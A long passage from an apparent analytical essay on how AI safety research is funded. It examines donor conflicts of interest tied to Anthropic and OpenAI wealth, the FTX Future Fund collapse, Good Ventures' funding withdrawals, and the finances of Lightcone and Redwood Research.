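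Many technical researchers could also earn at least as much at an AI company, plus shares. Someone who turns that down is probably not exaggerating the danger for the salary. But nearly half of the field works on policy, governance and advocacy, and many of those people have no such offer. A safety researcher who moves to a company may still have a job that exists because people think AI is dangerous. People also have reputations and friendships to protect, and a higher offer elsewhere doesn't remove that pressure.

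Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk have all called for slower development, although leaders of AI companies have obvious reasons to play down the danger and do not need donors' grants. Their warnings can also serve their companies, because a product that sounds frightening also sounds powerful, and rules can be harder on new competitors. The companies also have some ties to the donors. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the husband of Anthropic's president once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

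A philanthropist who pays for AI safety research gains little from a false alarm, whereas a company that pays for a study of its own product usually profits from a favourable result, whether or not it is true. The philanthropist also has good reason to want accurate answers, because the money could go to something else if the danger proved small. However, a donor who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars would be embarrassed to be proved wrong, and a donor who also owns shares in an AI company has more complicated interests.

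None of this rules out a selection effect. Suppose 1,000 capable people study the arguments about AI, 100 find them convincing, and donors hire those 100. Everyone in the field is sincere, formed their view before being paid and might earn more elsewhere. A journalist who interviews them will find complete agreement, even though 900 of the original 1,000 were unconvinced. Those 900 work on other things and have little reason to publish their objections.

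### Motive and soundness

AI safety researchers who depend on worried donors clearly have a motive to find danger. That motive does not show whether their arguments are sound, because someone without a grant could make the same arguments. If a researcher reports that an AI system deceived its testers and publishes the test, others can repeat it. Who paid for the work then matters little to whether the result is correct, though it may explain why the researcher chose that test.

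It matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as an estimate of the chance of human extinction or a forecast based on secret evidence. Most people know little about how AI works and have to rely partly on whom they trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain AI system is dangerous, and then hears one researcher's opinion. The reader can update that estimate with Bayes' rule:

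odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if harmless)

The table uses invented numbers for two researchers, one with no stake in the answer and one whose job depends on donors who are worried about AI.

| | No stake | Paid by worried donors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of a warning if it is harmless | 30% | 70% |
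| Reader's estimate of danger after a warning | 25% | 13% |
| Reader's estimate of danger after reassurance | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The funded researcher's warning still raises the estimate of the danger, but by much less than a warning from someone with no stake. Reassurance from the same researcher is almost as informative as it would be from someone with no stake, because it goes against the researcher's interest. If donors strongly favor people who are likely to give warnings, a reader may learn little more from a hundred warnings than from one.

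Taylor argued that readers cannot avoid these questions by studying only the technical arguments, because social pressures also affect which arguments get published. That is a good reason to look for objections from people outside the field. Reassurances about AI from Andreessen and Sacks deserve similar skepticism, because investors in AI have reason to give them whether or not the technology is safe.

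## The view that AI-company wealth will make researchers too lenient

Andreessen and Sacks accuse donors of rewarding alarm. Other critics fear that as more donations come from people who own shares in AI companies, researchers will avoid conclusions that would hurt those companies. Both complaints could be true of the same researcher, who might exaggerate the danger of AI in general but be lenient toward the company whose shares fund their salary.

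Most of this worry is about Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### The new money

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders said they would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. By November it was worth $112 billion at the share offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). One per cent of that is $1.12 billion, a little more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

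On 18 October, Anthropic itself promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). It also matches shares that its staff donate. According to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, and about half of the staff take part.

The founders' pledge, the staff programme and the fund together amount to roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares, according to the company's figure in Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that is about $300 billion. Subtracting the pledge and the fund leaves about $110 billion for staff gifts and the match, though this estimate is imprecise because the 20 per cent figure is rounded.

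| Source of money | Approximate value | How firm it is | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | A promise without legal force | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Subject to stockholder approval when announced | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic staff gifts and match | $110 billion | Completed gifts are final, promises may not be | Each donor decides |
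| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion or more | The foundation already owns it | About $250 million expected in 2026 |

Little of this money can reach charities soon. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, although the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026. David Callahan, editor of the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, but he expected the founders to keep their promise eventually.

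Unlike a gift to a foundation, the Public Benefit Fund will be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, which had not disclosed who would oversee it or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Unless Anthropic gives control of the fund to someone else, its own board will have the final say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that has the right to elect most of the board and whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. This offers some protection against the fund serving shareholders, but experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

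The fund can also grow faster than the company, because the board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the company is worth 100 at the baseline, the fund's 5 per cent stake is worth 5. If the company's value rises to 150 and the board adds the shares, the fund's stake becomes 7 per cent, worth 10.5. A charity that hoped for grants from the fund would therefore have more to gain from a rising share price than an ordinary shareholder.

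The fund may be an unlikely source of money for AI safety charities, however. Anthropic says its AI safety research will stay inside the company because the work also has commercial value. Its main example of what the fund might do is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $850 billion valuation OpenAI reached earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth more than $220 billion. The conflict of interest is more direct than with Anthropic's founders because the foundation controls an AI company and also plans to fund people who study whether such companies are safe.

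### Existing ties to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 and led the work on its new safety policy, published in February 2026. The policy recommends that large AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A group that owns no Anthropic shares but depends on donations from people who do would meet the requirement only if "financial interest" is read narrowly.

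*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from June 2026, looked for signs that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants and found none. Its claim that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence is overstated, because Coefficient Giving has a conflict-of-interest policy. But a policy on formal conflicts does little to stop people from valuing a former boss's opinion. The article also says Coefficient Giving has distributed a total of $336 million since 2011, when the true figure is more than $8 billion.

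Jaan Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the scores. Despite these ties, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score since it began, though Anthropic still ranks first.

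Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times story excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The transfer removes the motive of private gain, but the couple still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because the nonprofit would then have more to give away. Until they name it, grantees cannot tell whether any of their funding depends on Anthropic's share price.

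Many ordinary staff also have ties, though looser ones. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Coefficient Giving, Longview and Astralis all advise large donors on AI safety and would like to advise these employees too.

### How independence could fade without dishonesty

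In March 2026, an essay called "EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose" based an argument on these facts. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a process in which competition pushes people into a situation none of them wanted. The essay concedes that the name fits imperfectly, since the people involved mostly cooperate, and that a better description might be "regulatory capture", which usually means a regulator coming to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

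The argument starts with effective altruists' decision to treat AI safety as a top priority, which led people who shared their views to join AI companies. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, and their staff are now rich and want to give, so they turn to the movement's advisers and funds. Those advisers recommend, among others, the groups that evaluate AI companies. Even if nobody pressures researchers directly, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's growth, such as those whose tests feed into its safety policy, are then likely to receive more money than groups that want Anthropic to slow down or submit to an outside authority.

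On this view, the field loses its ability to say that a company should be constrained. The author compares it to a research institute that depends on a drug maker whose drugs it tests. The drugs may be good, the researchers honest and the institute's reports so far accurate, but the institute has become less able to report that a drug doesn't work, and this happened before anyone needed such a report. Showing that every researcher is sincere therefore does not answer the argument.

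The problem might not correct itself, for two reasons. First, employees learn what "AI safety" means partly from their colleagues, so they may sincerely come to think that the best safety work is the kind their employer does. Their donations would then reinforce that opinion outside the company. Second, nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, so donors must rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom work at AI companies or at charities with the same funders.

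Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, made a similar guess about who would benefit. It expected Anthropic's staff to favour evaluations, technical research and moderate policy proposals, and to avoid groups that want less regulation. It expected them to give little to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. METR, an obvious candidate for such gifts, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, but still depends on the companies for access to their models. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

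Taking the money could also damage a charity that remains independent. One commentator warned that opponents could easily describe groups with such donors as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. A legislator who hears a favourable assessment of Anthropic cannot tell whether the assessor would have been as willing to publish an unfavourable one.

The Moloch essay makes predictions that could prove its argument wrong. If the argument is right, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. Groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest of the field, and METR should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding constraints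 on Anthropic.

The first prediction could easily come true. If other funders kept giving the $1,852 million expected in 2026 each year, Anthropic's donors would pass 40 per cent of total funding by giving about $1,235 million a year. That is 1.1 per cent of the founders' pledge, valued at the offering price.

The second would be harder to interpret. Many groups that want binding limits work mainly through lobbying, which private foundations can barely fund. Some donors may also think these groups campaign badly. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Applicants usually cannot see why a funder said no, and Coefficient Giving's main donor has publicly called for Anthropic to slow down. Slow growth at PauseAI would fit the Moloch essay's theory, but it would also fit the limits on funding lobbying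 or donors' doubts about the group's campaigning.

### What a constraint would cost a donor

Suppose a charity campaigns for a rule that would reduce Anthropic's value by 20 per cent. If nothing else in the donor's portfolio changes, then:

change in donor's wealth = share of wealth in the company × change in the company's value

The founders' $112 billion pledge implies that together they owned shares worth $140 billion at the offering price, or about $20 billion each if divided equally. Under the rule, a founder with $20 billion in shares and no other wealth would lose $4 billion, of which $3.2 billion would come from the money promised to charity and $0.8 billion from the money the founder planned to keep.

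A founder who cared nothing for luxury would still have a reason to oppose the rule, because it would cost charities four times as much as it cost the founder. Someone who planned to spend the $3.2 billion on malaria nets could sincerely believe that the rule would kill children. The founder might still support the rule after concluding that it reduced the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the loss. But that judgement is difficult, and the founder would be making it with $4 billion at stake.

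The charity itself loses income if it succeeds. If the founder gives away 5 per cent of the promised money each year, the yearly total falls from $800 million to $640 million. If the charity receives 1 per cent of that total, its income falls by a fifth, from $8 million to $6.4 million, even if the founder bears no grudge and divides the money as before.

Very few reports could bring about a rule that cuts a company's value by a fifth. But a report that raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point would reduce the seven founders' combined wealth by an expected $280 million, which is 28 times the size of a $10 million grant to the charity that wrote it.

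The next table compares donors with different investments. It assumes that a rule affecting only Anthropic would send some customers to OpenAI and raise OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, while an industry-wide rule would cut both companies' values by 20 per cent.

| Where the donor's wealth is | Rule for Anthropic only | Rule for all AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| All in Anthropic | −20% | −20% |
| Half in Anthropic, half in OpenAI | −7.5% | −20% |
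| All in OpenAI | +5% | −20% |
| A tenth in Anthropic, the rest outside AI | −2% | −2% |

Wealth from several AI companies can partly balance out, as some people expect, because a charity that Anthropic's owners dislike could look for money from OpenAI's (middle column). But this works only for criticism of a single company. Owners of every AI company stand to lose from the strict limits on the industry that the campaigners most want (last column). Money that comes mainly from outside AI, as Moskovitz's Facebook fortune did, gives a charity more protection than money from two rival laboratories.

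Donors can reduce the conflict by selling Anthropic shares. Once a donor-advised fund has replaced its Anthropic shares with other investments, a fall in the company's value no longer reduces what the fund can give. Charities and funds that keep their shares become small investors in Anthropic. The shares Anthropic adds to its staff's gifts carry no vote, so the recipients would share in the company's losses without a say in its conduct.

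### Technical research, campaigns and standards

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller fears that the new money will go to one kind of work. He thinks people at Anthropic assume, often without saying so, that scientists with enough talent and money can make a superhumanly capable AI safe, perhaps within a few years. In his view, they also assume that building more advanced AI helps because researchers learn how such systems work, and that technical research reduces the danger more than laws, treaties or public pressure would.

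Miller rejects all of these. He expects Anthropic's donors to pay for many technical researchers who will work in or alongside AI companies and never challenge them. He doubts the donors will pay for a campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI, or to raise concern about it in China. He also expects the companies to cite the research as proof that they take safety seriously, which could reassure voters and legislators when they should be worried.

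The writer he was answering agreed with him about where the money would go but disagreed about whether it would do harm. She thought research on making AI safe was worth pursuing even if it might fail, but she urged small donors to support lobbying groups instead because those groups were much shorter of funds. Tax law partly supports her argument, because donor-advised funds can pay for little lobbying. Anthropic works with Daffy, a provider of these funds, so much of the staff's money may be unavailable for campaigns even if the donors want to fund them.

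Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given about $401,000 to four such candidates' campaigns by March 2026. These donations are evidence that people with Anthropic shares will fund more than technical work, but not that they would fund a campaign for the ban Miller wants.

Abraham Rowe is concerned about standards rather than leniency. About six months before FTX fell, Rowe drafted but never published a post about the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist. In it, Rowe warned that one bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation and that its moral standards seemed to be slipping. Rowe later wrote that getting funded in the FTX period took little more than sounding like an effective altruist. Rowe has had some of the same feelings again since people began to expect money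 from Anthropic. People have offered Rowe jobs that pay far more than Rowe needs and bring no clear benefit to the world, and have pressed Rowe to move to San Francisco to gain influence. Many of Rowe's acquaintances now seem to spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

Rowe does not accuse Anthropic of fraud, calls it a legitimate company, and thinks the new money will probably do good overall. These are one person's impressions, and Rowe is unsure how accurate they are. Still, they suggest how dependence could begin before any grant arrives, since people who hope for a donor's money may already be adjusting their plans to suit that donor.

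Readers of Rowe's post disagreed about whether wealth had changed anyone's mind. One said he knew few convincing examples, and that the people he had met who took jobs making AI more capable had seemed comfortable with such work from the start, which would be a selection effect. Another replied that intelligent people whose judgement had been corrupted would still give thoughtful reasons for what they did, so a critic who demanded obvious cases would find hardly any, however common the problem was. The most helpful evidence would be records of people's opinions from before they received shares, such as old forecasts and blog posts.

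### How much the donors differ

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time of the offering. If half of them give through the matching programme, the field could gain more than 2,600 donors with different opinions. A charity that offended one of them could approach another. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role.

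The founders' pledge gives much less protection of this kind, because only seven people control the $112 billion, and they have run a company together. Even the staff's gifts could become concentrated again if most donors ask the same few advisers what to support. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play an overwhelmingly dominant role and sees plenty of room for other organisations.

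Not everyone with wealth from Anthropic is reluctant to see the company constrained. Moskovitz said on the day of the offering that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He had little money at stake, because Facebook had already made him rich and he had given the Anthropic shares away. An employee whose savings are all in Anthropic shares has more to lose. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent AI safety figures also broke openly with Anthropic, but they did so before the offering, when most of the new money could not yet have reached anyone.

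Several of the donors cared about these causes long before AI made them money. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety six years before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 about the donation he had made the previous year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that when both were doctoral students, they discussed which charities did the most good. This history makes it unlikely that the founders took up giving to protect a company. It is weaker evidence about their judgement today, because Amodei had no shares in an AI company in 2010, and an honest donor can find it harder to accept an argument that would cost them $4 billion.

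## What happens to jobs when a large funder withdraws

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and lasted about nine months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund's website listed $132 million in 262 grants and investments by June. The average was about $500,000. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the total had reached $160 million by September.

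FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's team resigned that day and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. The $160 million is the amount the fund had awarded, and grantees never received some of it.

### People who had relied on the money

Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, after the fund awarded him $158,000 for his fees and living costs. He was still waiting for the money when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, Howcroft reported. He found none, asked the university to put his place on hold, and left the next day.

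*How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* describes how the agency's founder lost all his funding for the following year within days. The agency gave free technical help to EA charities. In his first six months, he had worked with about 45 organisations and individuals and, by his own estimate, saved the organisations at least 900 hours. He had decided to move from Amsterdam to Brussels, set up a Belgian foundation and hire a developer and a director of operations. He would also have received a salary and an employment contract, which he needed for Belgian residency.

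He had chosen a type of foundation that needed approval by royal decree, and the paperwork took so long that the Future Fund never paid him. He lost the grant but had no FTX money to return. Nobody had started either of the two new jobs, so the people who might have filled them do not appear in any count of layoffs.

Organisations with other income coped better. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, with instalments due in 2023 and 2024. Kahn reported that when the foundation put these on hold, ProPublica's leaders told staff the work would continue with other money. Our World in Data, a research website, had turned down an offer of $7.5 million after its trustees checked the donor, so it had no lost grant to replace.

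### The repayment claims

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because the people running the bankrupt company wanted to recover it for FTX's customers. US bankruptcy law can require the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing, which here meant since about 13 August 2022. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return its money by the end of the month and threatened legal action if they refused. Such a claim can hurt a charity more than a cancelled grant, because the charity may already have spent the money on wages.

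Most individual recipients probably had less to fear than they thought. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and none had received a formal demand by April 2023. The lawyer did not know how hard the estate would pursue small claims, which it had two years to file. One American who had received more than $150,000 was trying to give the money back anyway.

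Larger organisations did have to pay. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, as much as its British and American arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*). The money came from what remained of the FTX grants and from other donors who had agreed to this use, so the projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not pay for the settlement. Effective Ventures then decided to turn the projects into separate organisations.

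The estate also sought $4.9 million from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training charity, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong. The claim covered payments going back to March 2022, well before the 90-day period, according to a press report copied by Longterm Wiki. By the time FTX went bankrupt, Lightcone had spent or committed its FTX money, much of it on renovating a former hotel in Berkeley. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter. Its head, Oliver Habryka, asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but was refused.

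### How other funders responded

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. Karnofsky explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would have to choose among many more applicants and therefore reject a larger proportion of them. It paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and EA community building for about a month while it decided how much stricter to be, so people who had never received FTX money also had to wait.

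Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises, continued to consider urgent requests, and offered money where its main grantees would otherwise have suffered harmful disruption. It gave $753,162 to help individual FTX Future Fund grantees move to other work, enough for about 38 people at $20,000 each. It also made separate grants to organisations that had lost FTX money.

Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about how generous a rescue should be. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year. Another thought FTX's approval did not prove that a project was worth funding, and suggested three-month exit grants to give people time to find other work. FTX had approved grants quickly, so some of those projects might not have lasted under a more careful funder.

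Other donors replaced only part of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $18 million in 2022, expected to give between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. Four new grantmaking bodies together committed less than $10 million that year, some of it from existing donors. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short by $450,000 a month and the EA Infrastructure Fund by $550,000. The Infrastructure Fund had paid for the Altruistic Agency's first year, so it was the obvious place for the agency's founder to ask for more money.

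The field's full-time workforce still nearly tripled in the three years to September 2025. The collapse seriously harmed some people, though, and the workforce totals don't show how many of them found another job in the field.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024, although it was not short of money and expected its total giving to rise. It announced that this work made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. It had already told the affected grantees, and it apologised to them and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

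Those percentages are shares of the donor's budget, and a grantee could lose a far larger share of its own. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on a programme and drops the $8 million that goes to four specialised charities. The programme shrinks by 8 per cent, but each charity may lose nearly all of its income.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it had stopped funding. Todd later named some of them, such as the rationality community and research on digital minds. A commenter in *An update from Good Ventures*, a discussion on the EA Forum, said it had also dropped work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

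In that discussion, Moskovitz gave reasons that had little to do with how much the grants cost. Every area he funded also took attention, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money, and added stress. Insect welfare, for example, was cheap to fund, but he was not convinced it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows and pigs. He had long deferred to others on such questions and no longer wanted to. He also felt responsible for what grantees did, could not know them all, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the matter to its staff. He would rather give up some good opportunities than continue.

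Some readers thought Moskovitz was mainly protecting his reputation. He replied that this was too narrow a description, although he did think some of the work had downsides for the wider movement. One commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. Habryka argued that the new policy amounted to a blacklist of certain people and methods, because his organisation could not get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, a priority he shared with Moskovitz.

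These grantees lost funding despite good research and a good relationship with a grantmaker. Lightcone believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. But Good Ventures would no longer accept a recommendation to fund Lightcone, according to Lightcone's 2024 appeal, which Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*.

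In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider more right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. A charity with two years of reserves might have found the withdrawal a temporary inconvenience, but one with three months would have closed or found other donors long before the policy changed.

### How Lightcone survived

Lightcone began losing funding before the 2024 announcement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded it $2.96 million over two years, including $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*. Habryka complained that the decision came without warning after six months of delays, when he still expected to discuss his plans.

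Habryka had started Lightspeed Grants to make it easier for donors other than Tallinn to fund the field. He stopped working on it largely because of the cut. Moskovitz, who also wanted more funders, said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged the project.

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3 million for the next 12 months, beyond what it expected to earn. Its runway was therefore:

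$200,000 ÷ $3,000,000 a year ≈ 0.07 years, or about 24 days

Habryka appealed to the public for donations and warned that Lightcone would probably have to close or make very large cuts if it raised less than $2 million. It had raised just over $2.1 million when the appeal ended in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also continued to support it.

Lightcone could also earn money by renting out Lighthaven, the former hotel, for conferences and courses. The venue brought in $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Lightcone also needed $1.7 million for its other projects and $1 million for interest postponed from the year before. Donations covered the remaining $3.1 million almost exactly, so about half of Lightcone's income that year came from customers.

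The venue gave Lightcone income that no foundation controlled, but it also added a large bill that did not shrink when donations fell. Lightcone needed about $2 million in donations for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised by June, though some gifts may have come by other routes. Lightcone has so far survived losing two of its three largest funders, but its staff have had to plan one year at a time, and its leaders have spent much of their time raising money.

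Lightcone is also an unusually favourable case, because it could ask thousands of LessWrong readers, some of them rich, for money. A research group read only by a few specialists would have found it much harder to raise $2 million in a few months.

### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research's tax returns seem to show a sharper withdrawal. Its revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presented this as a sign of how fragile such organisations are, but acknowledged that a grant cycle might have ended. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the returns on ProPublica, with executive pay and other wages added together.

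| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.90 | 12.05 | 10.04 | 0.02 |
| Spending | 2.34 | 12.76 | 12.59 | 2.92 |
| Pay included in spending | 0.67 | 5.06 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| Net assets at end of year | 11.56 | 10.85 | 8.30 | 6.50 |

Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes. If Redwood could spend all of them and kept to its 2024 budget, its runway at the end of that year was:

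$6.50 million ÷ $2.92 million a year ≈ 2.2 years

An organisation with enough money to cover more than two years of spending was in no immediate danger, whatever its revenue that year. Over the four years, Redwood took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million.

Accounting rules help explain the swing. A US charity normally records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money is meant to last several years. Suppose a donor promises $9 million for three years of work, and the charity spends $3 million a year. It will report $9 million of revenue in the first year and none in the next two. Its net assets will be $6 million at the end of the first year, then $3 million, then zero. Someone who looked only at revenue would think the donor had left after the first year, even though the charity was spending the grant as planned. If the grant depends on conditions,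 the charity records the revenue as it meets them, and the swing is smaller.

Redwood's 2021 tax return shows that it received $13.9 million, spent $2.3 million and kept the rest for later years. By 2024 it had enough left from earlier grants to operate without a new one.

But Redwood did become much smaller. Its spending fell by 77 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and its pay bill in 2024 was 85 per cent lower than in 2022. Four of the technical staff listed on the 2023 return left during that year, and another left in July 2024. Part of the fall in spending may be due to Constellation, a shared workspace whose head of operations was on Redwood's 2022 payroll. If Constellation became a separate organisation, its costs would have left Redwood's accounts even though the jobs continued elsewhere.

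Most of the known departures came in 2023, when Redwood still received about $10 million, so the lack of funding on its 2024 return cannot have caused them. Redwood's leaders might have expected less money and cut staff early, or changed their research plans and needed fewer people. The returns are consistent with either explanation and do not show that a funder withdrew.

### What a larger grant does to the risk

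Redwood's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, did not leave for good. In 2026 it announced a two-year grant of more than $70 million. Each year's share is about 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. The grant was part of a policy of encouraging the strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, including more computing and higher salaries.

If Redwood grows to spending $35 million a year, its 2024 reserves of $6.5 million would last less than ten weeks, compared with 2.2 years at the 2024 rate of spending and about six months at the 2023 rate. To have 2.2 years of runway at $35 million a year, Redwood would need about $78 million in reserves, so even saving all $70 million would not be enough.

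The average also understates the problem, because a growing organisation spends most at the end of a grant. Suppose Redwood spent $25 million in the first year and $45 million in the second. When the grant ended, it would need $45 million a year to keep the same staff and computers. It could cut its computing budget within weeks, but staff would be harder to cut that quickly because they have contracts, rent and children at school.

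Funders other than Coefficient Giving that offer some way to apply expect to give about $142 million to AI safety in 2026. Redwood alone would need a quarter of that to replace its Coefficient Giving grant. When Coefficient Giving's farm animal fund ends a grant, it often provides a final year of support at the same level. Doing the same for Redwood would cost $35 million.

The grant may still be worthwhile, because Redwood can do far more research with $35 million a year than with $3 million, and someone who works there for two well-paid years may leave with savings and better skills. But Redwood's staff will depend on a single renewal decision more than its 2024 staff did.

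### Whether varied income makes charities more stable

Having more donors makes losing all income less likely but losing some income more likely. Suppose all donors give the same amount and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year.

| Number of donors | Charity loses all its income | Loses at least half | Loses at least one donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
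| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.2% | 34% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 65% |

The average loss is 10 per cent of income in every row. A second donor almost removes the risk of losing everything but nearly doubles the risk of losing at least half, so a charity that cannot survive on half its budget would be worse off with two donors than with one. With four or more donors, a disastrous year becomes less likely, though it is more common for at least one donor to leave.

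*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined the results of 40 studies and found that charities with more varied income were in slightly better financial health. Raising money from many sources takes staff time, which may cancel part of the benefit. Some of the association may also arise because financially healthy charities find it easier to attract new kinds of income.

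Most research of this kind measures variety by type of income, such as donations, government grants, fees and investments. By that measure, Lightcone's income is varied because of its venue. A charity funded by ten foundations counts as no more varied than a charity funded by one, because all of its money comes from donations. The research therefore offers little guidance on the most important question for AI safety charities, which is whether to replace part of one foundation's money with grants from several others.

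The table's assumption that funders are independent is also optimistic. Cryptocurrency and technology shares both fell in 2022, so FTX's grantees lost their funder just as Open Philanthropy had less to give. Both funders' money depended on investors' enthusiasm for technology, so a charity supported by both had less diverse income than it appeared.

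## What other fields show about sponsors and conclusions

A charity that could not survive without its main funder has a reason to avoid conclusions the funder would dislike. The best evidence on whether people in that position reach different conclusions comes from medicine, where companies and public bodies often test similar treatments and most clinical trial reports list their funders. Researchers can therefore compare results by funder.

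### Drug and device studies

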